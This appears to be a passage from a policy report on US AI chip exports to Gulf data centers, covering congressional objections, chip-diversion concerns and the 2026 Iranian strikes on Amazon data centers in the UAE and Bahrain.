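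Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the CSIS study of the UAE, and Chris Chivvis warned about the threat from drones in the Washington Post before the war with Iran. Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, written in the first days of the war, paraphrases them as arguing that this threat made the UAE and Saudi Arabia "dangerous homes for critical AI data centers". Winter-Levy had also commented on drafts of Egan's study, so agreement among these analysts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

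The evidence for the warning had been public for years. In 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and stopped the production of 5.7 million barrels a day. In 2024, four cables under the Red Sea were cut, which disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A data center can therefore lose its connection to users without being hit itself. These risks exist even if the host government is a loyal ally, and they don't depend on any assumption about superintelligence.

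Marks draws a more hopeful lesson from Abqaiq. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, contained the damage because it had spare capacity and reserves, and the air defences that protect refineries could protect data centers as well. The comparison works better for the air defences than for the reserves. An oil company can cover an outage from storage, but computing can't be stored, so a cloud company needs working chips in another place and has to pay for capacity that it doesn't normally use.

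Events have supported Winter-Levy and Chivvis's assessment more than any other analyst's. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported in September 2026 that Amazon's damaged sites were still offline.

### Whether the deals keep China out

Supporters of the deals worry more about the United States staying out, arguing that the Gulf states will build AI data centers anyway and that China will supply them if the United States doesn't. *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, says the Trump administration believed export controls had cost American companies sales that could have funded research. Nvidia, for example, earned $17 billion in China in a year, against more than $61 billion in the United States. The administration was betting that Gulf sales would bring in enough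 money and innovation to outweigh the risk of losing technology to adversaries. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in Riyadh that with "a friend like Saudi Arabia" this was "not a risk".

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argued that the Gulf states were hedging between Washington and Beijing, so whoever supplied them first would set the standards. It also argued that, as the United States withdrew troops and closed bases in the region, American-backed data centers could take over part of the bases' role.

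Much of this depends on whether China could have supplied the chips. Officials close to the technology industry tended to think it was nearly ready to, but the figures in Just Security suggest otherwise, at least for 2025. China was on course to make about 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips that year (300,000 910Bs and 100,000 of the newer 910Cs), all less advanced than Nvidia's latest, while the Emirati quota alone was 500,000. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. Egan cites an estimate that Chinese hardware was at least four years behind, and she calls the near-term risk of a complete Gulf switch to China minimal. Chavez, however, thought China was advancing quickly and that the United States could lose the market if it made decisions slowly.

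China's ability to supply the Gulf complicates both sides' arguments. If China could not supply it, Washington had no need to hurry or offer generous terms, which weakens the supporters' case. But a host's threat to return to Chinese suppliers would then be mostly empty, so critics would have less reason to fear realignment. If China is ready to step in, as some supporters believe, a host that can buy from Beijing isn't tied to American technology. The deals bind the Gulf most tightly when China has little to offer, which is also when the United States needs them least. Egan's advice to keep measuring China's chip output and adjust export policy accordingly is therefore more useful than either side's general view of Gulf loyalty.

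Just Security pointed out that much of the money the Gulf states had promised to invest in America came from selling oil to China. Beijing could ask for something in return for those purchases even if it had no chips to sell.

Critics also thought US companies would build in Abu Dhabi what they would otherwise have built at home, while supporters expected Gulf capital to pay for more AI infrastructure overall. Just Security leaned towards the critics, reasoning that companies that could build in the Gulf would push less for changes to US permit rules. If Gulf data centers do replace American ones, companies will have less capacity at home to fall back on, which would make every loss considered here larger.

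Just Security treats Washington's power to withhold licences as usable leverage, while commentary from the Center on Global Energy Policy calls the new policy "almost impossible to reverse". They are judging different things, because Washington can stop future shipments but can't recover technology that spies have already copied. Spies can steal from a loyal host as well as a disloyal one, so Sacks's assurance about Saudi Arabia's intentions doesn't address the commentary's concern, which is with China's and Russia's. The commentary still doesn't side with the critics, because export controls had failed to stop Huawei and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and may even have spurred them on.

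The war raised the objection that close ties to America could make Gulf data centers targets. Neither side had emphasized this in the 2025 debate over the deals, when columnists and analysts mostly treated those ties as protection. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that Iran came to see the data centers as fair targets because the Gulf states had chosen America over China to build them, and because Washington used them to support military operations. If that is right, the deals made realignment less likely but an attack more likely. The comparison with military bases in War on the Rocks is then less reassuring, since bases are among the first things an enemy attacks. It is hard to tell from outside how much the ties to America contributed to the strikes, because Iran fired at targets across the Gulf and might have hit Amazon's buildings even without the chip deals.

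## Congress on chips and data centers in the Gulf

Members of Congress have mainly warned that American technology could reach China through the Gulf data centers. Nine letters and statements from January 2024 to August 2026 all raise that danger, and in three, members also object to moving so much American computing abroad. None mentions an attack on a data center, a coup or a contested succession, although two were written after the Iranian strikes of March 2026. Congress's own researchers have covered the war and Emirati politics, but only in general reports on the UAE.

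### The letters about G42

Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on January 3, 2024, three months before Microsoft announced its investment in G42. He asked her to consider putting G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. If she decided against it, he wanted her reasons by February 2.

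Gallagher relied partly on documents his committee had reviewed. They linked G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that Gallagher said supported China's armed forces. He also cited G42's dealings with Huawei and with the Chinese genetics company BGI, some of whose subsidiaries were already on the Entity List. He thought Microsoft's and Dell's technology could leak to G42's Chinese affiliates because both companies did business with G42. This is evidence of business and research ties, but Gallagher did not point to any chip or server that had reached China through G42.

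Two other Republican chairmen made a milder request that July, as Microsoft's deal moved towards a second phase that would send sensitive technology to the UAE. In a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar asked the White House to give them an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state before any technology was transferred. They noted that the Emirati president had recently discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing. But they supported working with companies like Microsoft, and asked for much stronger safeguards rather than an end to the deal.

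Committee staff had trouble gathering their own evidence. An anonymous committee spokesperson said the Emirati ambassador had "personally intervened" to stop them from meeting G42 and Emirati officials, according to WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. The spokesperson spoke for one side of the dispute, but if the account is right, the Emirati government decides whether G42 talks to outsiders and could probably also decide whether an American inspector gets into a data center.

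### Whether anyone could divert the chips

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected to the Gulf deals on May 13, 2025, two days before the US and UAE presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. He feared that China would use such arrangements to "siphon" American technology, and he called for stronger export controls in law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia*.

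Six days later eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Elizabeth Warren and the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, urged the administration to reconsider the deals. They warned that China's military could train models in Gulf data centers and then use those models against American troops. As evidence they cited both countries' partnerships with Huawei, joint exercises with Chinese forces and links with Chinese military universities. As in Gallagher's letter, these are reasons to distrust the host countries, but they don't show how China's military would get access to the computers.

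The administration and Nvidia replied that the systems were too large for routine smuggling to be practical. In May 2025, David Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, pointed out that a rack of the newest chips weighs about two tons. Sacks said an inspector could visit the data center and count the racks.

The argument that servers are too bulky to smuggle is convincing when the fear is that someone will quietly empty a finished building in Abu Dhabi, but less so when it is that the servers will never arrive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July 2026 that his agents had helped to obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one concerns whole servers.

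Counting racks also can't detect a Chinese customer who rents computing power over the internet, because no hardware leaves the building. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) lists this kind of remote access among China's main methods of getting American technology, along with smuggling and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, both Republican chairmen, made the statement after a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies. It covers China's access to American technology in general and is not evidence that any of this has happened in the Gulf.

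The government's other reply is that G42 has improved. MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that a US official called the company's system for guarding chips "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department statement in which officials acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment" that was already operating. This is more than the CSIS researchers could establish in 2024, when they had to take much of G42's account on trust. But the officials praising G42 belonged to an administration that wanted the sales to go ahead.

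Even if counting racks is easy, as Sacks said, American officials still have to check that the controls work, and there are few people to do it. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testified that enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle. He had 25 enforcement officers posted abroad to cover the whole world and wanted 65. He also asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

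Democrats objected again in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. Krishnamoorthi called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded a briefing, according to a statement from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said at a hearing that national security should never be for sale, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Neither lawmaker offered new evidence of diversion.

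### Dependence on the Gulf

Five Democratic senators and two Democratic House members gave the clearest congressional warning about dependence in a joint statement of May 16, 2025, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump's Middle East AI* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). They wrote that the United States could come to rely on the Middle East for AI, as it once relied on the region for oil and now relies on Taiwan for advanced chips. They also thought the deals would deprive American developers of scarce chips. They asked the administration to sell only to trusted companies, in reasonable numbers and with credible security standards.

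Aschenbrenner had made the comparison with oil a year earlier. The lawmakers did not estimate what share the Gulf would have to host before the dependence became dangerous. With 200 MW finished in Abu Dhabi, the Gulf is still far from Taiwan's position in chips.

The seven lawmakers also rejected the claim that China would supply the Gulf if America didn't, arguing that China made fewer and worse chips than the deals offered. For 2025, the production figures in Just Security support their argument. Three of the seven also signed the Senate letter of May 19, so twelve lawmakers in total signed the two documents.

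Moolenaar, who had become chairman of the House China committee, was the only one of these lawmakers to put numbers on dependence. In a letter of June 27, 2025, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), he welcomed the UAE deal and proposed conditions for it and for others like it:

- No American hyperscaler should have more than 49% of its advanced computing capacity overseas.
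- No single country without a defence treaty with the United States should host more than 10% of the world's computing power for training frontier models, the most capable ones.
- All training of frontier models should take place in the United States, and the resulting weights should stay under American physical and legal control.
- Agreements should limit total computing power, not the number of chips.

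The UAE would fall under the 10% limit because its defence agreement with the United States is not a mutual defence treaty. A host limited to 10% could not hold the quarter of all computing capacity that Aschenbrenner and Patel imagined a Gulf government seizing. But the proposals don't fit together well. The 10% limit would matter only if the stricter rule, which would keep all frontier training in the United States, had already failed. The 49% limit is also loose, because a company could comply with it and still lose almost half of its capacity in a crisis abroad.

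The proposal about computing power would correct a weakness in the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year. If the next generation of chips is twice as fast, the same quota would allow twice the computing power without renegotiation.

Moolenaar also came closest to discussing realignment. He wanted to prevent partners from becoming "independent centers of frontier AI development that could constrain American options", which is close to Egan's worry about the UAE no longer needing the United States. He wrote that countries benefiting from American AI "must choose sides" by refusing military agreements with China and restricting their investments there. The investors he named included Lunate, the Abu Dhabi fund that took over G42's Chinese holdings.

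The UAE has not chosen sides in that sense. Chinese state media announced a third annual air exercise with the Emirates in December 2025, seven months after the campus deal, but Emirati media did not report it, according to the January 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*. The same edition quotes presidential adviser Anwar Gargash as saying in 2022 that the UAE had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers". US chip policy became more generous anyway, so the administration did not enforce Moolenaar's condition.

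The lawmakers said less about Gulf investment. Moolenaar regarded Emirati investment in the United States as a benefit, while the eight senators called promises of such investment "illusory". Neither letter addresses Egan's concern that Gulf investors might gain leverage over American AI companies.

### The reaction to the July 2026 rule

Democrats objected when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into its favoured export category in July 2026, citing chip diversion and the president's finances. The financial objection concerned World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that two of Trump's sons had helped to found. Press reports in early 2026 said that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, had bought 49% of the company days before Trump took office.

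In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren demanded that Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify. On August 19, Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, sent Lutnick a letter with six questions (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked whether he had discussed export policy with the company or the president's family, which departments had approved the change, and what the UAE had done to reduce the risk of diversion. They also requested the text of any agreement with the Emirati government and set a September 2 deadline. Kessler had already testified that he had taken part in no conversations about export policy with the company or the family, but he did not say whether Lutnick had.

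The timing of the stake and the chip deals gives Congress reason to ask whether one bought the other, but doesn't prove it. The suspicion is itself a risk for an American company with servers in Abu Dhabi, because a later administration might reverse a decision it considered corrupt. Just Security wrote that the upgrade could be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changed.

The administration had eased export controls to recognise the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It was therefore using the war as a reason to send the UAE more chips. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again that July, Just Security reported, but the August letter does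 not address whether the chips would be safe from attack.

The nine documents compare as follows:

| Letter or statement | Chinese access | Offshoring or dependence | War | Regime instability | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, January 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | Consider blacklisting G42 |
| McCaul and Moolenaar, July 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | Intelligence assessment first |
| Krishnamoorthi, May 13, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Stronger controls in law |
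| Warner and six others, May 16, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Trusted buyers, fewer chips |
| Warren, Schumer and six others, May 19, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reconsider the deals |
| Moolenaar, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Limits on computing abroad |
| Krishnamoorthi, November 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Briefing |
| Warren, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Testimony |
| Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, August 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Answers and documents |

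The explanation is probably partly institutional. Four of the nine come from members of a House committee on China, and export controls, the main tool Congress has given the executive for keeping chips from a rival, can't stop a drone attack. The pattern is therefore good evidence of what Congress considers its business, but it is little help in judging how likely an attack or a coup is.

### War and succession in the research reports

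The Congressional Research Service, which writes non-partisan briefings for members of Congress, updated its report on the UAE on January 20, 2026, five weeks before the war. The report said that Gulf governments had advised Trump against attacking Iran because they feared retaliation. Its section on AI covered China, licenses and the number of chips, but did not connect the fear of retaliation with the data centers.

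The summary of the January edition says that the two governments had announced Emirati plans to buy 500,000 advanced chips a year, but the body of the report attributes that number to a single press story about an option the administration was still considering.

The September 30 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) moved the war to the front of the report. It says Iran had targeted the UAE more than any other Gulf monarchy and had shown that it could damage the country's young AI industry. Projectiles or debris also damaged a generator at the Barakah nuclear plant and the Habshan gas-processing plant, which will not be fully operational before 2027. The report lists this as general infrastructure damage, but it is also relevant to data centers' power supply.

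The September edition misidentifies a damaged Amazon facility in Abu Dhabi as Stargate UAE, a separate project meant for OpenAI. According to Just Security, Iran hit Amazon's data centers and threatened Stargate in a video, while satellite images suggested that work on the Stargate site was continuing. A member of Congress who relied on this edition would wrongly believe that Iran had already struck Stargate.

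The report is more useful on how war might lead the UAE to realign. If the war left Iran more assertive and American protection looking weaker, the UAE might want to depend less on the United States. The analysts add that no other power could give it comparable military help, and that embracing America's competitors could alienate the United States, its most important protector. They also describe the opposite outcome, in which joint economic pressure weakens Iran and brings the UAE and the United States closer. They don't say which outcome they expect.

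Both 2026 editions call the Emirati political system "notably stable". Their evidence is that the presidency passed by constitutional procedure in 2004 and 2022. Those successions are reassuring, but they are little guide to what would happen if the ruling brothers disagreed. President Mohamed bin Zayed has made his eldest son, Khaled, crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and has also given a good deal of power to his brothers, including Tahnoon, who controls G42. Even an uncontested succession could change Tahnoon's standing. The analysts describe these arrangements but don't consider what they mean for American companies.

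They also report a clash between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the two countries that host the American projects. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft struck an alleged Emirati shipment of armoured vehicles in Yemen, where the two governments backed rival forces, and the UAE then said it would withdraw its remaining troops. None of the nine congressional documents discusses how a worse dispute would affect American companies with sites in both countries.

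### What Congress can do

Committees can hold hearings, demand documents and, if the majority agrees, issue subpoenas. Individual senators can delay nominations to pressure a department. Congress can also write reporting duties into law, decide how many inspectors the Commerce Department can afford, and change the export-control statutes.

Congress has a more direct role in arms sales than in chip sales. The administration has to notify Congress of large arms sales, and members can then propose a resolution to block them. Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed one in March 2026 to block F-16 munitions for the UAE. Commercial chip exports don't go through that process. Congress also doesn't get a vote on every understanding with a Gulf government. Its role depends on whether the administration chooses a treaty, a nuclear cooperation agreement, an executive agreement or some other form, according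 to a Congressional Research Service report on possible US–Saudi agreements.

Several bills would strengthen Congress's hand, though most have China as their main target:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in January 2026, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported.
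- The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern, among which Warren counts the UAE. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, and its sponsors introduced it again as a separate bill the next month.
- The Chip Security Act would require technical safeguards on advanced chips. Moolenaar wanted it to include reports of each chip's location, with a duty on manufacturers to tell the government about diversion.

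In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced more bipartisan export-control bills. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the White House and industry were likely to object. Of the three bills above, the Chip Security Act would do the most to counter smuggling from a Gulf site. A location report would show that a chip had moved to China, but not that a user in China had rented one in Abu Dhabi. As their sponsors describe them, none of these bills deals with air defence, insurance or the loss of a site in a war.

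Kessler's appearance before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026, the day the Commerce Department published the UAE rule, shows how little a hearing can achieve by itself. His prepared testimony covered steel tariffs and Chinese software in cars but did not mention the UAE. Members of both parties pressed him on weak enforcement, according to Legis1. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that he also told them the administration no longer intended to replace the Biden-era diffusion rule. The general framework that officials had promised in 2025 is therefore not coming.

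The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced. Warren, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove wrote their 2026 letters and statements as members of the minority, so Lutnick was free to ignore them. Just Security expected before the vote that scrutiny of the Gulf deals would grow if Congress changed hands, because the majority in either chamber can compel testimony and documents. Restoring the old controls by law would be much harder, because Trump could veto the bill and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. Until he leaves office, Congress is therefore more likely to find out how the administration made the UAE decision than to reverse it.

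## CSIS before and after the Iranian strikes on data centers

In early 2026, shortly before the war with Iran began, CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warned of an attack on data centers, which none of the congressional letters had mentioned. Mona Yacoubian, director of CSIS's Middle East Program, and Samuel Zabin, an intern there, wrote the paper. After the strikes, Joseph Farsakh, a non-resident associate of the same program, asked in *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* whether the Gulf states' closeness to Washington had made them targets.

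### Compute as the new oil

Yacoubian and Zabin use "compute" to mean the infrastructure and resources that power AI. They take the comparison with oil from the Pax Silica Declaration, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chains whose signatories include the UAE and Qatar. According to the declaration's prologue, the 20th century ran on oil and steel, and the 21st runs on compute and minerals.

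Yacoubian and Zabin think much of the comparison between oil and data centers holds. Oil fields and data centers both need enormous investment before they earn anything, which ties companies and governments together for years. Governments restrict trade in both, and enemies try to disrupt it. The most important similarity, in their view, is that armies need both as much as civilians do, so a serious disruption of either threatens national security.

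The comparison between compute and oil fails because oil comes from particular places, and whoever controls those places can refuse to sell it. Compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, and no single country controls them all, so a Gulf government could not impose an embargo like the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Yacoubian and Zabin think the various chokepoints still allow some pressure, though it is "far more limited and conditional".

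This usefully corrects Aschenbrenner and the seven lawmakers who compared dependence on Gulf data centers with dependence on Gulf oil, because a host that withheld its data centers would still need American chips. But it applies only to someone who wants to control compute. An attacker who merely wants to interrupt it could do so by hitting any one of the power supply, the network cables or the buildings.

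Yacoubian and Zabin still expected American dependence on the region to grow. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, a share projected to triple by 2028, while permits and overloaded grids delay construction. Yacoubian and Zabin called the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI, which was premature because testing had not begun on even the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus.

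The CSIS warning rests on the two precedents that other analysts also cite, the 2019 attack on Saudi Aramco and the cutting of four Red Sea cables in 2024. The Aramco attack is the stronger precedent because the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed responsibility for it. They deny cutting the cables, which ships' anchors can also sever by accident, so the 2024 case is weak evidence that anyone is willing to attack.

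They concluded from this that Iran and its allies, which had attacked pipelines and refineries in earlier conflicts, could also attack data centers, the power plants that supply them and the cables off Yemen. They asked the Trump administration to count such attacks among the possible consequences of a war with Iran. They also objected to the 2025 National Security Strategy, which ranked the Middle East below other regions. In their view, the United States could not put so much computing power in the region while giving it less attention.

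### The strikes of March 1

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and started fires, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*. Another drone damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon Web Services said the Emirati sites "were directly struck" but said only that the Bahrain strike was close by, as quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

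The drones damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and in some places the water used to fight the fires did further damage. A data center can fail even if its server halls survive, because its cooling units and generators are outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the analysts who had warned about drones before the war, said that knocking out some of the chillers could take a whole site offline (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

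Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building by dividing each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. Amazon's Emirati region has three zones. The arrangement works well against accidents, which rarely strike two places at once, but an enemy can deliberately hit several zones in one night. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* identifies this as the limit the strikes exposed.

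Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region, along with business software. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) puts the disruption at more than 24 hours. AWS told its customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Customers with all their copies in the Gulf could not do this. Storing copies within one region is often cheaper because moving data between regions costs more, Virginia Tech computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu explained in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026).

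The law may also have prevented some customers from moving their data abroad. In the early 2020s, Gulf governments passed laws requiring sensitive public-sector data to stay inside the country. Responsible Statecraft argues that these laws kept the data in the buildings under attack. AWS later said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, so the laws cannot have stopped most of them. They may still have stopped government agencies, which hold the kind of data the laws cover.

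On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date.

Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati one in 2022. Both are general cloud sites that serve banks and shops, while most of the assessments discuss giant AI campuses. An AI campus would probably be easier to replace in that its owner can keep copies of the model weights on another continent, but harder in that a company training a model on one huge cluster would need an equally large cluster elsewhere to continue.

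### Threats, truces and the return to Bahrain

After the strikes, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) issued a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The list included facilities belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, according to Farsakh.

On April 3, IRGC Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari published a video threatening Stargate UAE, with satellite imagery of the site. According to Small Wars Journal, he said Iran would strike if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was thus threatening an American project in Abu Dhabi to protect its own infrastructure. The assessments written before the war had expected the host government to use this kind of leverage. The UAE could do little to meet Iran's condition because the United States would decide whether to bomb.

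The video also revealed where Stargate UAE is. According to The Straits Times, two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The base's air defences might help protect the campus, but a missile aimed at the base could miss and hit the data center.

The fighting then stopped and started several times:

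- April 8: a truce brokered by Pakistan took effect. The Gulf states reportedly had no seat at the negotiations.
- Mid-June: the United States and Iran signed an interim deal. On June 22 they agreed on a roadmap to a permanent agreement within 60 days, as Arab News' *Vance says US-Iran talks lay ‘good foundation’ for final peace deal* (2026) reported.
- June 27: Iranian state media said Iran had attacked US sites in the Gulf in response to American strikes.
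- July 10: Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to continue talks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump: US agrees to Iran talks, ceasefire over* (2026).
- July 21: the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with cruise missiles.
- July 25–26: Trump halted the bombing after 13 nights, and Iran said it would hold its fire for as long as the Americans did, according to Abdallah and Elwelly (2026), in *Iran says it still controls strait, not seeking talks*.

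The extent of the damage from the July attack is uncertain. In the CNBC report *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) could not verify the IRGC's claim. Just Security accepted that missiles had hit the Amazon sites, but not that the missiles had destroyed them. In March, AWS had reported one damaged facility in Bahrain. By September, the damage there extended to several availability zones, which is consistent with further hits in July but does not prove them.

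A successful strike would have interrupted little service, because the Bahrain region had been offline since March, but it could have set back the repairs. A data center remains at risk after a first strike, so a company that rebuilds during an unsettled truce may lose the new equipment in another attack.

The pause in July did not lead to peace, and the conditions for another round of strikes on data centers were still in place in December. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February, both of which had brought only temporary pauses. Iranian negotiators were in Doha for more talks at the end of October, according to Reuters' *Iranian negotiators in Doha to continue talks to end the US-Iran war* (2026). *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December 2 Trump was no longer seeking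 an agreement and Israel was pressing for new military action. A Saudi-led coalition was also fighting the Houthis in Yemen.

### How the CSIS warning fared

| Warning before the war | What happened |
|---|---|
| Iran or its allies could attack data centers | Iran damaged three Amazon sites on March 1 and claimed another attack on Bahrain in July |
| They could attack the energy supply that data centers need | Iran hit Gulf energy plants, but Amazon attributed its March outages to damage at its own sites |
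| They could cut undersea cables | By March 9, fighting and Houthi threats had put the Hormuz and Red Sea cable routes in danger at once |
| Data centers would tie Washington more closely to the Gulf | The United States eased chip exports to the UAE in July, partly to reward its support in the war |

Within weeks, the strikes proved Yacoubian and Zabin right about the attacker, the region and the kind of target. They did not estimate the likelihood of an attack or how long a damaged site would be out of use. A reader in February would have learned from them that companies should prepare for an attack, but not how much to spend.

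The cable warning is harder to judge. According to Kahn, seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network intelligence firm Kentik, said that closing that route and Hormuz together would be globally disruptive and that he knew of no earlier case. He was describing a possible disruption, and the danger remains because the Houthis still held the port of Hodeida in December.

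The war also tested the comparison between computing and oil, because Iran disrupted both at once. The Strait of Hormuz carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. Farsakh recounts that its closure removed an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity from Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait, and that attacks on Qatar's gas plants at Ras Laffan pushed European gas prices to a four-year high. The damage to the data centers mainly hurt people and companies in the Gulf. Amazon's cloud division took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its annualized sales rate reached a record while its Bahrain region was down.

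On this evidence, Gulf compute is not yet as important as Gulf oil, because the world could do without three cloud sites far more easily than without shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. That could change if the campuses reach several gigawatts and other countries have no spare chips. For now, an attack on a campus would hurt its operator and customers much more than the American economy.

### Whether alignment drew the attacks

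According to Farsakh, the Gulf states thought that in return for investing trillions in the American economy, they could rely on Washington for protection. After Iran attacked them in a war they hadn't started, he writes, senior advisers in the royal courts began to ask whether the alliance had protected them or "paint[ed] a target" on them. He doesn't name any of these advisers, so this claim is hard to check.

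As evidence, Farsakh compares the Gulf states. The UAE had gone furthest in building ties with Israel. It signed the Abraham Accords, which normalised relations, and worked closely with Israeli intelligence and security agencies. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance from Israel, and Farsakh writes that Iran attacked them less fiercely. The Congressional Research Service agrees that Iran targeted the UAE more than any other Gulf monarchy.

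Another possible explanation for the attacks is that the UAE has built its economy on being a safe place for foreign business, which gives an enemy many ways to hurt it. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of responding to military strength with economic damage, in which Iran also fired at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Under this explanation, the UAE would attract such attacks even if it had never signed the Accords.

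Farsakh's own figures also make hedging look less attractive. Qatar and Kuwait are his models of a more independent foreign policy, but he cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long conflict could shrink their economies by as much as 14% each, against about 5% for the UAE and 3% for Saudi Arabia. Iran's list of technology targets also included sites in Qatar. Keeping some distance from Washington may have spared the two countries some drone attacks, but it did not prevent disruption to their exports.

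Saudi Arabia is only weak evidence against the idea that AI ties in particular attract attacks. It had signed large deals with Nvidia and Amazon, and its sites do not appear on the list of 29, but Amazon's Saudi region had not opened when the war began, so Iran had fewer American data centers to threaten there. The evidence that military ties made a country a target is therefore better than the evidence that chip deals did.

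Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington without breaking with it. They would keep doing business with America but refuse to bear the burden of wars they weren't consulted about. He thinks this is "unlikely to redirect Gulf technology investment". Yet he also writes that Gulf capital slows or goes elsewhere when governments doubt the partnership, and ends by warning that leaders who feel endangered by it will look for better terms from others. These two positions are compatible only if Washington changes its behaviour first, and Farsakh doesn't say how long Gulf governments would wait for that.

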